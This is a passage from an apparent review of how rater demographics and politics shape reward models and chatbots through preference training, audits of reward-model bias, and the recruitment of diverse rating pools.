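The choice of algorithm had a larger effect than the choice of raters. When Ali and colleagues trained models on both toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, reduced it by 0.020 using the same ratings. Training on emotional awareness alone reduced toxicity by about 0.15. Much of what these unfiltered models learned may therefore have been ordinary politeness, which raters from every group would have taught them.

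### Feedback from Democrats and Republicans

Researchers who simulate raters can control a pool's composition exactly. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (September 2026), Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues created synthetic users from surveys that record how American Democrats and Republicans answered each question. They were mainly interested in feedback from chatbot users, who choose their product, rather than from paid raters, whom a developer recruits. Both kinds of feedback can become preference pairs, so the experiment is informative about both.

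The researchers began with 500 questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ widely. The model wrote eight answers to each question, each of which had to select one of the survey's options. For each question, 50 synthetic users each supplied a preference pair. A synthetic Democrat preferred the answer whose option had the most support among real Democrats and rejected the one whose option had the least. Synthetic Republicans did the same based on support among real Republicans. The researchers trained one copy of the model on preferences from users who were 90% Democrats, and the other on preferences from users who were 90% Republicans. Both copies had the same starting point, questions and answers to compare.

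Törnberg and colleagues then asked the copies 160 new questions, also selected for their large partisan gaps. Averaged over five training runs per model, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers to 40.9% of the questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In all 15 runs, the copy trained mostly by Democrats gave answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats. Random differences in training would not favour one side every time, so this consistency is the best evidence that the raters' politics caused the change.

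The size of the political shift is a separate matter. For each answer, the researchers calculated

political margin = share of Democrats who chose it − share of Republicans who chose it

Suppose 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans want a stricter law, and the rest do not. The answer in favour has a margin of 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, and the answer against has a margin of −0.30. If one copy favours the stricter law and the other opposes it, the political gap between them on this question is 0.60. If the two copies split like this on 40% of questions and agreed on the rest, their average gap would be 0.24.

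The actual gaps were much smaller, averaging between 0.02 and 0.05 in the runs that Törnberg and colleagues used to calibrate a later simulation. Many of the differing answers must therefore have gone in the unexpected direction or had little partisan meaning. Some may have differed by chance, a possibility the researchers did not test by training two copies of the model on feedback from pools with the same composition.

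The synthetic users also had stronger group loyalties than real people. In the example of the stricter law, every synthetic Democrat prefers the answer in favour and every synthetic Republican prefers the answer against, so the shares preferring the stricter law are 90% in one pool and 10% in the other. If real people preferred the answer that matched their own opinion, the shares would be:

mostly Democratic pool: 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.67

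mostly Republican pool: 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.43

The synthetic pools differ by 80 percentage points and the real pools by 24. Törnberg and colleagues describe their design as a stress test, and the divergence they measured is weak evidence of how far real feedback would move a model.

The size of the effect depended heavily on how strongly the models were trained. The headline results come from two passes through the data with fairly large adjustments to the model. With one pass and adjustments a third as large, the copies differed on only 3.1% of the new questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral, although the feedback came from the same synthetic users. A very lopsided pool could therefore have almost no effect on a model's political answers after light training but a large effect after heavier training.

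### Topics the raters never saw

To test whether the models had learned more than which answers to give to particular questions, Törnberg and colleagues removed one subject at a time, such as foreign policy, from the training data and then asked about that subject. The Qwen copies still chose different answers 34% or 40% of the time, depending on how the researchers worded the instructions. The political gap between the copies was from two thirds to more than four fifths as large as when the training covered every subject. Qwen had apparently learned which positions tend to go together in American politics, so feedback about welfare could affect its answers on immigration.

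The other models were less consistent. Mistral's political shift carried over reliably only to economic policy and welfare. The direction of GPT-OSS's shift varied with the subject and the wording. The tests had only eight questions on foreign policy and at most 48 on any subject, so the results for individual subjects are rough.

So keeping political questions away from a lopsided pool may not be enough if the pool still rates related subjects. But this experiment used only political subjects for training, so it cannot show whether preferences about cooking or programming would have the same effect.

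### Mixing the feedback

Törnberg and colleagues also tested whether sharing feedback between the two copies would keep them similar. They used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 20 synthetic users per question, and replaced a growing share of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. The middle column below shows the pair of pools roughly equivalent to each mix, assuming the general population is evenly split between the parties.

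| Feedback from the general population | Rough equivalent | New questions answered differently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90/10 against 10/90 | 31.9% |
| 25% | 80/20 against 20/80 | 21.3% |
| 50% | 70/30 against 30/70 | 16.9% |
| 75% | 60/40 against 40/60 | 10.0% |
| All | 50/50 for both | 3.8% |

The average political gap fell from 0.057 to 0.009. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact numbers could change in a repeat, but divergence fell steadily and by a large amount.

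The last row also partly fills in the missing comparison. With full pooling, the copies learned from separate random draws from the same population, so 3.8% is a rough estimate of how much they differ by chance. On that estimate, chance accounts for little of the 31.9%. But the estimate comes from one small model under one set of training conditions, and it does not carry over directly to the three larger models.

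Adding more synthetic users from the same lopsided pool instead raised the share of differing answers, from 20.6% with 10 users per question to 26.9% with 20 and 32.9% with 50. Each extra user also added more training, and the experiment did not separate the effect of more users from that of more training.

A chatbot trained on feedback from a balanced pool may still give Democrats and Republicans different answers if it can tell which party they belong to. In another single-run test, the researchers trained each model on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, with a note in every prompt giving the user's party. Mistral learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers to between 19 and 24% of new questions, while Qwen2.5-1.5B did so for only 3 or 4%.

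### Who chooses which chatbot

If people with different politics use different chatbots, feedback pools become lopsided without the developer choosing this. Törnberg and colleagues draw on a companion experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared answers from four AI systems and picked one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude. The partisan gap in choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in a later one, even though the researchers paid for accurate answers in the later task. In 71% of cases, people went back to a model they had previously preferred.

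Brand names do not seem to explain all of this loyalty. Some participants saw the systems' names, while others saw neutral labels. The figures used in the study's simulation imply that about 77% of people who saw the names returned to the same model, compared with 65% of those who saw the labels. Choosing at random among the four models would give 25%.

Sorting is stronger when a chatbot is openly partisan. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), participants chose between fact-checking chatbots designed to lean left or right. The left-leaning one was chosen by 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and no moderates, the left-leaning chatbot's users would be about 71% liberal and the right-leaning one's about 85% conservative,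 which is still more mixed than the 90/10 pools.

Ordinary chatbots would have much more mixed audiences. In a market with two chatbots and equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a 19.9-point gap would give each chatbot an audience split about 60 to 40. That split roughly corresponds, based on the pooling test, to copies of the model that differ on 10% of highly partisan questions, though chance may account for nearly four of those ten percentage points. Most real feedback is also about other subjects, which would dilute the political signal further.

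Most Americans who use a chatbot do not use Grok or Claude, the two with the most partisan appeal in the companion experiment. In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of adults said they ever used ChatGPT and 24% Gemini, compared with 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude. A widely used chatbot can still have a lopsided pool of raters if only some of its users give feedback, but Pew did not ask about that.

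Törnberg and colleagues simulated whether small differences between models could grow over time. Their 5,000 simulated users repeatedly chose among four models according to political fit, and each model moved towards the average opinion of its own users. Models that began slightly to the left or right attracted different users, learned from them and moved further apart. Shuffling the feedback between models nearly stopped this divergence, as did giving every model the same pooled feedback.

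The main simulation set users' sensitivity to political fit near the highest value the human data could plausibly support. Across the full range of plausible values, the models moved apart in some cases but not in others. A vicious circle is possible, but it assumes that people would notice the differences produced by the researchers' training and switch chatbots because of them. The researchers have no evidence of either.

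### Opinions hidden in neutral conversations

Lopsided feedback on political questions predictably changes a model's political answers. It would be more worrying if raters also passed on their opinions while rating answers about other subjects, because a developer could not prevent that by removing political content. AI models can pass traits to each other through unrelated data, which researchers call subliminal learning. For example, a model trained on number sequences written by another model with a preference for owls can pick up that preference, although the sequences never mention owls.

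A small experiment at Stanford University tested whether human raters could have a similar effect. The researchers used ratings from PRISM participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, leaving out conversations about values or controversial subjects. They paired the highest- and lowest-scored answers to make about 600 preference pairs for each country, and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on each country's pairs. They then compared the four copies' answers to international survey questions with the answers people in each country had given.

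The experiment found no sign that the four copies of the model had adopted their raters' national opinions. All four matched American and British opinion (similarity scores of about 0.74 out of 1) more closely than Chilean and Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72). The copy trained by British raters matched Chilean opinion very slightly better than the copy trained by Chileans did.

The researchers also calculated each copy's "own-country advantage", its similarity to its own raters' country minus its average similarity to the other three. The American and British copies had advantages of about 0.02, while the Chilean and Mexican ones had disadvantages of 0.03 and 0.02. None was statistically distinguishable from zero. Even if they had been, they would not have been evidence of transmission. Suppose training had no effect, and every copy scored 0.74 for the first two countries and 0.71 for the other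 two. The American copy's advantage would then be

0.74 − (0.74 + 0.71 + 0.71) / 3 = 0.02

and the Chilean copy's would be −0.02. The observed pattern is about what the starting model would have produced on its own, presumably because of its pretraining text.

The researchers found slightly more evidence of differences in style. They measured 22 features of the American and British copies' writing on neutral prompts, and three differed reliably, though only by small amounts. The American copy used more colons and a slightly wider vocabulary, and the British copy included more questions. A classifier using all 22 features identified which copy had written a text 53% of the time, but its accuracy varied so much between tests that this result can't be distinguished from chance.

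Even the small differences in style may not come from the raters' tastes. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the American and British training sets differed in their conversations as well as their raters. Each country also had only one training run, and two models trained on the same American ratings might also have differed in their use of colons.

Finding no transmitted opinions in such a small model, trained on so few preference pairs, does not prove that raters never transmit them. But the model's size cannot be the whole explanation, because Törnberg and colleagues used the same 0.5-billion-parameter model in their pooling test and shifted it substantially with openly partisan feedback. They also gave it up to 10,000 preference pairs, about 17 times as many as each country's copy received. Training the model on 10,000 neutral pairs from each country would test whether the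 subject or the amount of feedback made the difference, but PRISM's four country samples are too small to supply that many.

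## Whose views reward models and released chatbots reflect

Outsiders can rarely retrain a company's model with different raters, but they can audit it by comparing its scores or answers with those of different groups of people. A resemblance to one group does not prove that the raters caused it, because pretraining text and the developer's choices also affect what a model favours.

### Comparing rewards with opinion polls

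*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' opinions with those of American adults. Its dataset, OpinionQA, comes from Pew Research Center polls that recorded respondents' religion, income, politics and other characteristics. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) extended the method to seven open reward models. A reward model scores any answer it is given, even to a political question that a chatbot may refuse to answer.

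Elle gave each reward model 493 questions with every possible answer, then converted the rewards into shares:

share of an answer = e^(its reward) / sum of e^(reward) over all the answers

Suppose a question asks whether gun laws should be stricter, stay the same or be less strict, and the rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The shares can then be compared with the answers of two imaginary groups:

| | Stricter | The same | Less strict | Alignment with the reward model |
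|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 67% | 24% | 9% | – |
| Group A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.86 |
| Group B | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.56 |

When the answers have a natural order, alignment depends on the running totals of their shares. The reward model's totals are 67% after the first answer and 91% after the second, while group A's are 50% and 80%. The gaps of 0.17 and 0.11 add up to 0.28, which is 14% of the maximum of 2, so alignment is 0.86.

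The seven reward models were fairly similar in which demographic groups' views they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings). The similarity was strongest for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and weak for ethnic groups (0.30). The models matched Southerners, people with less formal education and people with incomes below $30,000 comparatively well. They matched Hindus, Buddhists and people who called themselves very liberal least well.

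Very conservative people also ranked near the bottom, so this does not mean that the reward models were conservative. The formula may partly explain the low rankings. If a reward model gave all three answers about gun laws the same reward, its alignment with both group A and group B would be 0.85, but its alignment with a group that split 90%, 8% and 2% would be only 0.56, whichever end of the scale that group favoured. A reward model that scores all answers equally can therefore seem to represent divided groups well and united ones poorly. Small groups may also rank badly because a few respondents give a poor estimate of the group's opinion.

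Alignment scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all three rewards by ten would lower group A's alignment from 0.86 to 0.65 without changing the order of the answers. Elle found that alignment scores depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group. In Elle's comparison of the models with PRISM participants, overall alignment ranged from 0.73 to 0.93.

Elle also tried adding a description of the target group to each question, such as a statement that the respondent was born female. This had little effect and often made the match worse. Results on a stereotype test varied by model. UltraRM gave its highest score to a stereotyped sentence 46% of the time and to one that contradicted the stereotype 35% of the time, while another reward model chose each about equally often.

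### Agreement with people's own ratings

PRISM allows a more direct test, because its participants scored chatbot answers themselves. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, calculated how often nine reward models put two answers in the same order as the participant had. They did this for groups defined by nine characteristics, then subtracted the lowest group's agreement rate from the highest group's. The gaps for five of the characteristics were:

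| Characteristic | Smallest gap in any model (percentage points) | Largest gap in any model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |

Most of the gaps for religion, ethnicity and location were statistically significant. But Li and colleagues' test compared pairs of answers, and each participant supplied many pairs, so the differences probably look more certain than they are. The gap for religion is also large partly because it is measured between the highest and lowest rates. With ten religious categories, some small, those rates will be further apart by chance than with three gender categories.

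A reward model can agree less often with one group even if it reflects that group's values as well as it reflects others'. Suppose it matches everyone's settled preferences perfectly, but members of one group move the slider carelessly and reverse their preference 20% of the time. The model would agree with that group 80% of the time, and changing the values it reflects would not raise that rate. The subjects each group raised may also affect its agreement rate.

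For a second test, Li and colleagues told language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, and had a reward model score the answers. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33, compared with −7.08 for Muslim and −7.23 for Buddhist answers. American answers averaged −5.30 and Latin American answers −6.10. The reward model was scoring impersonations by AI, so the Buddhist answers, for example, could have scored badly because they were clumsy or repetitive.

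Answers written for people located in Asia scored close to the American ones. Li and colleagues suggest this is because many raters live in Asia, but their results give little support to that explanation, since answers written for people of Asian ethnicity scored lower than those for White or Black people. The researchers also had no records of who had trained the reward models.

Their correction, Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM), takes pairs of impersonated answers that received very different rewards and retrains the reward model to minimise

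(1 − λ) × average squared difference in reward + λ × squared change in the model's parameters

A smaller λ makes the rewards more equal but moves the reward model further from its original form. For a reward model based on Llama, FaRM reduced the average gap in agreement from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points. But the model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models choose the better answer, fell from 94.5% to 86.1% on reasoning and from 92.7% to 87.5% on safety. A reward model based on Gemma showed a similar trade-off.

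A smaller gap does not necessarily benefit any group. A reward model that chose at random would agree with every group half the time, so its gap would be zero. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for some groups that had been poorly matched but fell slightly for some that had been well matched. FaRM also assumes that the two answers deserve equal rewards, which may be wrong if one contains a factual error. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) introduces a later method that reduced bias across several models while maintaining or improving their quality, so the loss of accuracy may not be inevitable.

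### The same answer in another dialect

Auditors can avoid some of these problems by holding the content fixed. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), which Sap and colleagues' study calls African American English. They took 1,843 RewardBench prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and rewrote the texts in AAL using software that applied grammar and spelling rules. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

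All 17 reward models chose the better answer less often in African American Language (AAL) than in White Mainstream English, the researchers' term for standard American English. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, a statistically significant drop for 12 of the models. One model favoured refusing a question about a PIN in standard English but favoured giving the number in AAL. Such a drop could make a chatbot less safe for people who write in AAL.

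The reward models also gave the African American Language (AAL) versions lower scores, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) between 0.44 and 1.03. Even when the prompt was in AAL, all 17 models scored a standard English answer higher than an AAL one.

However, AAL speakers had rated the output of the software's spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so the reward models may have given the texts lower scores for sounding odd as well as for being in AAL. Mire and colleagues also used the reward models to score 2,365 texts by real AAL speakers and their standard English translations. Six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored AAL higher and two showed no clear difference. This test is also limited, because the texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, unlike what reward models normally score.

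The evidence is therefore better for lower accuracy on AAL than for a general tendency to score it lower. Mire and colleagues suggest that one cause is the small amount of AAL in preference datasets. Raters with no prejudice against the dialect could produce the same drop in accuracy if they were never shown it. It is also unclear whether chatbots should reply in AAL, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

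A newer test changes only the person mentioned in the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gave identical answers higher rewards when the prompt described someone as white or male. This doesn't show that raters preferred white or male people, because the reward model could have learned the association from pretraining text.

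### Political lean

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) lists numerous studies that found a mild to strong left-wing lean in most leading language models, especially on polarised topics. Some studies it cites found right-leaning answers on particular subjects. In a survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, both Republicans and Democrats saw the models as left-leaning.

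In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German government agency's questionnaire that helps voters compare their opinions with the parties' positions. The models answered yes, no or neutral to 38 statements from the 2025 federal election. A full match with a party counted as 1, a neutral answer against a yes or no as 0.5, and opposite answers as 0. For each model, the researchers then calculated the average position of a hypothetical parliament, with seats allocated by the model's agreement with each party, on a scale from −100% (left) to 100% (right).

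All seven models came out left of centre:

| Model size (parameters) | Average distance left of centre |
|---|---|
| 7 or 8 billion | 9% |
| 32 billion | 14% |
| 70 billion | 22% |

Newer Llama models were about three percentage points further left than older ones of the same size. Translating the statements from German into English raised the average from 13.5% to 15%. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 scored close to an American model of the same size.

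The percentages depend on the scale, which follows the seating order in parliament. That order puts the Greens in the middle, so agreement with them counts as centrist, which probably understates the lean. The study covers only open models available by early 2025, and a one-word answer to a policy statement may not predict how a chatbot would discuss the policy with a user.

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) compared the scores that reward models gave to paired left- and right-leaning statements. Every ordinary open reward model they tested favoured the left-leaning statements, and larger models did so more strongly. They then removed explicitly political content from datasets about truthfulness and trained new reward models on what remained. In 11 of 12 cases, these models still gave left-leaning statements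 higher scores.

### What the effect of size can show

The truthfulness experiment is the most informative about raters because models of different sizes learned from the same data, so differences between raters cannot explain why the larger models usually leaned further left. Since the data contained no explicitly political examples, the reward models could hardly have copied raters' political choices directly. The lean probably came in part from associations the models formed during pretraining, which larger models may learn more thoroughly.

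In ordinary chatbots, a model's size is weaker evidence of where its political lean comes from. A larger model may learn its raters' preferences more accurately and so show any lean they have more clearly, or the smaller model may be less consistent. If two models had the same underlying lean but the smaller one answered half the statements at random, the smaller one would look roughly half as left-leaning. Exler and colleagues suspect that the training data are the main source of the lean, but say that its origin is uncertain.

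### Values from the starting model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, which already associates words with values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how far these associations survive training on people's preferences. They gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom".

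The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. Reward models based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The differences were moderate, with a Cohen's d of about 0.4.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. With a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but levelled off about a third of the way through. In further tests, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs. Another team's reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team used a training method designed to preserve more of the original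 model.

The starting models had already gone through instruction training, so earlier raters could have contributed to the difference. But Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the purely pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma. The difference between the two families also tended to grow with model size, which is consistent with the findings on political lean.

This is strong evidence that the same ratings can produce reward models with different values. It does not show how much of a chatbot's politics comes from pretraining, because the experiment used one-word answers and measured a contrast between achievement and relationships. Raters clearly had some influence too, since more of their ratings brought the two reward models closer together.

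### Instructions, candidate answers and AI feedback

Raters can only choose between the answers the developer shows them. If every candidate answer supports a carbon tax, even raters who oppose the tax have to reward an argument in its favour. This may matter because many models lean left and developers use models to write the candidates. A politically balanced pool of raters would then have few right-leaning answers to choose from.

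Written instructions can also give a model a political lean, whatever the raters' own opinions. If raters must penalise answers that could offend a minority, conservatives and liberals who follow the rule may both mark down the same answer. An auditor who saw only the finished model could wrongly conclude that the rater pool was liberal.

The developers of Starling, one of the seven reward models in Elle's audit, trained it on GPT-4's rankings instead of people's. Any bias in Starling is therefore little direct evidence about human raters, although people's ratings had helped to train GPT-4. AI feedback can also make different companies' models resemble one another. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found significant differences between demographic groups in all eight leading reward models it tested, and the pattern was similar in most of them. The paper suggests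 that similar training data and methods are a cause. Shared AI feedback could be one of those similarities, but so could shared pretraining text or rater pools recruited in the same countries.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one of ChatGPT's verbal habits to a reward used in training. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI eventually noticed that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the uses of "goblin". In 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward designed to encourage that personality had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. The habit spread to answers given without the personality, and some of those answers went into the training data for later models.

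OpenAI could test explanations other than the raters' tastes because it had the rewards, the training data and records of which users had chosen which personality. An outsider without that access might have guessed that the raters liked fantasy novels.

### Whether raters taught chatbots to "delve"

"Delves" appeared about 68 times as often in biomedical abstracts in 2024 as in 2020. Some commentators blamed raters in Africa for ChatGPT's overuse of "delve", on the theory that the word is more common in Nigerian English. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) compared collections of text from several countries and found no variety of English in which "delve" and 20 other overused words were especially common, although most of the collections had only about a million words.

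They also had 201 people in India choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. The result was inconclusive. Participants disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they associated it with ChatGPT.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares how two versions of Llama continued 9,853 abstracts. One version was only pretrained, and the other was also trained on instructions and human feedback. The word "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the pretrained version's text and 51.4 times in the other's. Pretraining text alone therefore cannot explain the overuse, but the comparison does not separate the effect of human feedback from that of instruction training.

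To test the role of raters, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the words the trained Llama overused and one with few. After excluding careless participants, the researchers had 4,039 choices, of which 52.4% were for the abstract with more of those words.

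RLHF could greatly amplify even a preference this slight. Under the simplified two-answer formula, odds of 52.4 to 47.6 become about 2.6 to 1 when β is 0.1, and about 15,000 to 1 when β is 0.01. These odds apply to whole abstracts that differed in many words, so they do not predict how often a chatbot would write "nuanced".

It is less clear that the preference was real. Juzek and Ward's main test treated all 4,039 choices as independent. Their second analysis allowed for differences between participants and between abstracts, but it tested whether the share was above zero, when the relevant comparison is 50%. That analysis had a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a true share of 50% remains plausible.

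The study also had no comparison group from North America or Europe, so it cannot show that raters' location or dialect mattered. Juzek and Ward point out that rushed raters anywhere might take sophisticated words as a sign of quality. If that is the cause, hiring in other countries would not solve the problem, but giving raters more time might.

### What an audit can attribute to raters

Auditing only the finished model cannot show how much of its bias came from raters. Auditors can learn more if the developer has also released the pretrained version, as Meta did for Llama. Suppose the pretrained model favours left-leaning statements in 60% of matched pairs, and the finished one does so in 70%. The ten-point rise reflects everything the developer did after pretraining, including its instructions, candidate answers and AI feedback. The raters could have shifted the model to the right while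 the instructions shifted it to the left by a larger amount.

A model's resemblance to a group does not show that people from that group trained it. Elle's reward models matched Americans with little formal education relatively well, but most of the surveyed InstructGPT contractors had degrees. The people who trained Elle's models may have had different backgrounds, but nobody can check without records of who they were.

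To isolate the raters' influence, auditors would need to know who gave each rating, that person's background, and the instructions and answers that person saw. They could then train copies of the same model on different groups' ratings, as Ali and colleagues did. When a developer withholds this information, auditors can still find that a model works worse for AAL speakers or favours one party's positions. Such a finding may be reason enough to correct the model, but it cannot show whether recruiting different raters would help.

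## Recruiting diverse rater pools

A developer that thinks its raters are too alike can recruit different people. Whom it needs depends on what the ratings are for.

| Type of pool | Who is in it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience crowd | Whoever accepts the job | Tasks where background matters little |
| Quota sample | A set number of people from each chosen group | Comparing groups |
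| Census-matched sample | The same mix of groups as the population | Estimating public opinion |
| Specialised pool | Members of a group that the content affects | Finding harms that other people may miss |
| Expert panel | People with relevant training | Factual and technical questions |

DIVE's raters were a quota sample, while PRISM's British and American groups were census-matched. Even a census-matched pool reflects the population only on the characteristics used for matching, so a pool with the right mix of ages, genders and ethnicities may still contain too few conservatives.

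Experts have biases too. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) describes two earlier studies of expert labels. Waseem found that crowdworkers were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to wrongly label content as racist or sexist. But Davidson and colleagues found that a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets in language associated with Black Americans as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets in language associated with White Americans.

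### Why a representative pool can miss a small group

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and 10% of the pool, and five randomly chosen raters judge each item. The chance that none of the five belongs to the group is

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

So 59% of items get no rating from the group. Another 33% get one, which the four other raters can outvote. The group makes up a majority of the raters on fewer than 1% of items.

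The developer would need 29 raters per item to have a 95% chance of including at least one member. If a rating takes two minutes and raters earn $15 an hour, rating 33,000 items would cost about $480,000 with 29 raters each, compared with $82,500 with five.

The problem is worst when a vote settles each item separately. A reward model trained on every rating still gets 10% of its data from the group, although it averages those ratings with everyone else's.

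Oversampling is cheaper than adding raters. If the developer recruits half the pool from the group, only 3% of items (0.5^5) will have no rating from it. But the group now has half the influence. To restore the population's proportions, the developer can multiply each rating by a weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

Here the weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for members of the group and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for everyone else. Suppose members rate a joke's offensiveness at 4 out of 5 on average and everyone else rates it at 2 on average. The unweighted average is 3 and the weighted average is 2.2, which is what a representative pool would give on average.

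Reweighting therefore cancels the group's extra influence, but the developer still learns more about what its members think. In a pool of 100, their average rating comes from 50 people instead of 10. The estimate for the whole population, however, becomes less precise. If ratings vary equally in both groups, the 100 weighted ratings give about the same precision as 61 from a representative sample (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares).

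A developer that wants to know what the public thinks should reweight the ratings to match the population. If it wants to find harms to a particular group, it may prefer to look at that group's ratings separately, since averaging them with everyone else's would hide those harms. Reweighting also cannot represent a group with no raters, and if a group has only one or two, a large weight magnifies one person's habits.

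### A test of specialised pools

Goyal and colleagues tested whether people rate comments that mention their own group differently than other people do. A vendor recruited three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: one identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 comments from news sites, for a total of 382,500 ratings. A third of the comments mentioned Black people, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest were not labelled as mentioning either group.

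The differences between the pools were mostly small. Compared with control raters, the odds that raters in the two specialised pools would apply each label were:

| Label | LGBTQ raters | African American raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 4% higher | No significant difference |
| Identity attack | 10% higher | 6% higher |
| Insult | 8% higher | 6% lower |
| Profanity | 4% higher | 5% higher |
| Threat | 22% higher | 40% higher |

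If a control rater had a 50% chance of calling a comment toxic, an LGBTQ rater would have a 51% chance. Even the largest gap, which is in rating threats, is small in absolute terms when threats are rare. If control raters saw a threat in 2% of comments, African American raters would see one in about 2.8%.

The statistical test, like Pei and Jurgens's model, did not estimate a separate effect for each rater, so a few unusually strict raters in one pool could have produced some of the smaller gaps.

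Overall averages hide disagreements in opposite directions. One commenter wrote of feeling "the same fear for the gay members of my family". Four of the five control raters called this toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. Another comment complained that a news story didn't mention that the killer was black and the victims were white. All five African American raters found it toxic, and no control rater did. A filter trained only on the control pool would be more likely to remove the first comment and keep the second.

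The average toxicity scores from a specialised pool and the control pool differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments. In these cases, the control pool found the comment toxic more often than the specialised pool did. Of the comments with large gaps, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of those with no gap.

Chance could explain many of these gaps. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the average ratings from two sets of five raters in the same pool will differ by at least a point about 11% of the time. Comments about identity may also divide people within every pool. Goyal and colleagues could have measured these within-pool differences by comparing two control pools, but they had only one.

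Screening may have hidden some real differences between raters. Candidates answered 50 test questions and needed at least 75% correct, and the vendor then chose the highest scorers. Such a test removes careless people, but also people whose idea of toxicity differs from the researchers'. Goyal and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the test. Raters also knew that the vendor had assigned them to pools by identity, which may have led some to answer as representatives of their group.

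The researchers then trained a separate toxicity classifier on each pool's ratings. Each score below is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Test | Control | LGBTQ | African American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a hate speech test | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| News comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

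The classifier trained on labels from LGBTQ raters did best on two tests and worst on the third, while the one trained on labels from African American raters did worst on those two and best on the third. Because there was only one classifier per pool, some of these differences may be due to chance. The news comments also had labels from an ordinary crowd, so a classifier that had learned an affected group's view could score lower because of it.

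Recruiting raters from one group did not reliably help other groups. The classifier trained on African American raters' labels was better than the control at recognising harmless sentences containing "Muslim", but worse for those containing "gay" and "queer". A developer that wants to protect several groups may need several pools and a rule for resolving their disagreements.

### Preferences that no answer offers

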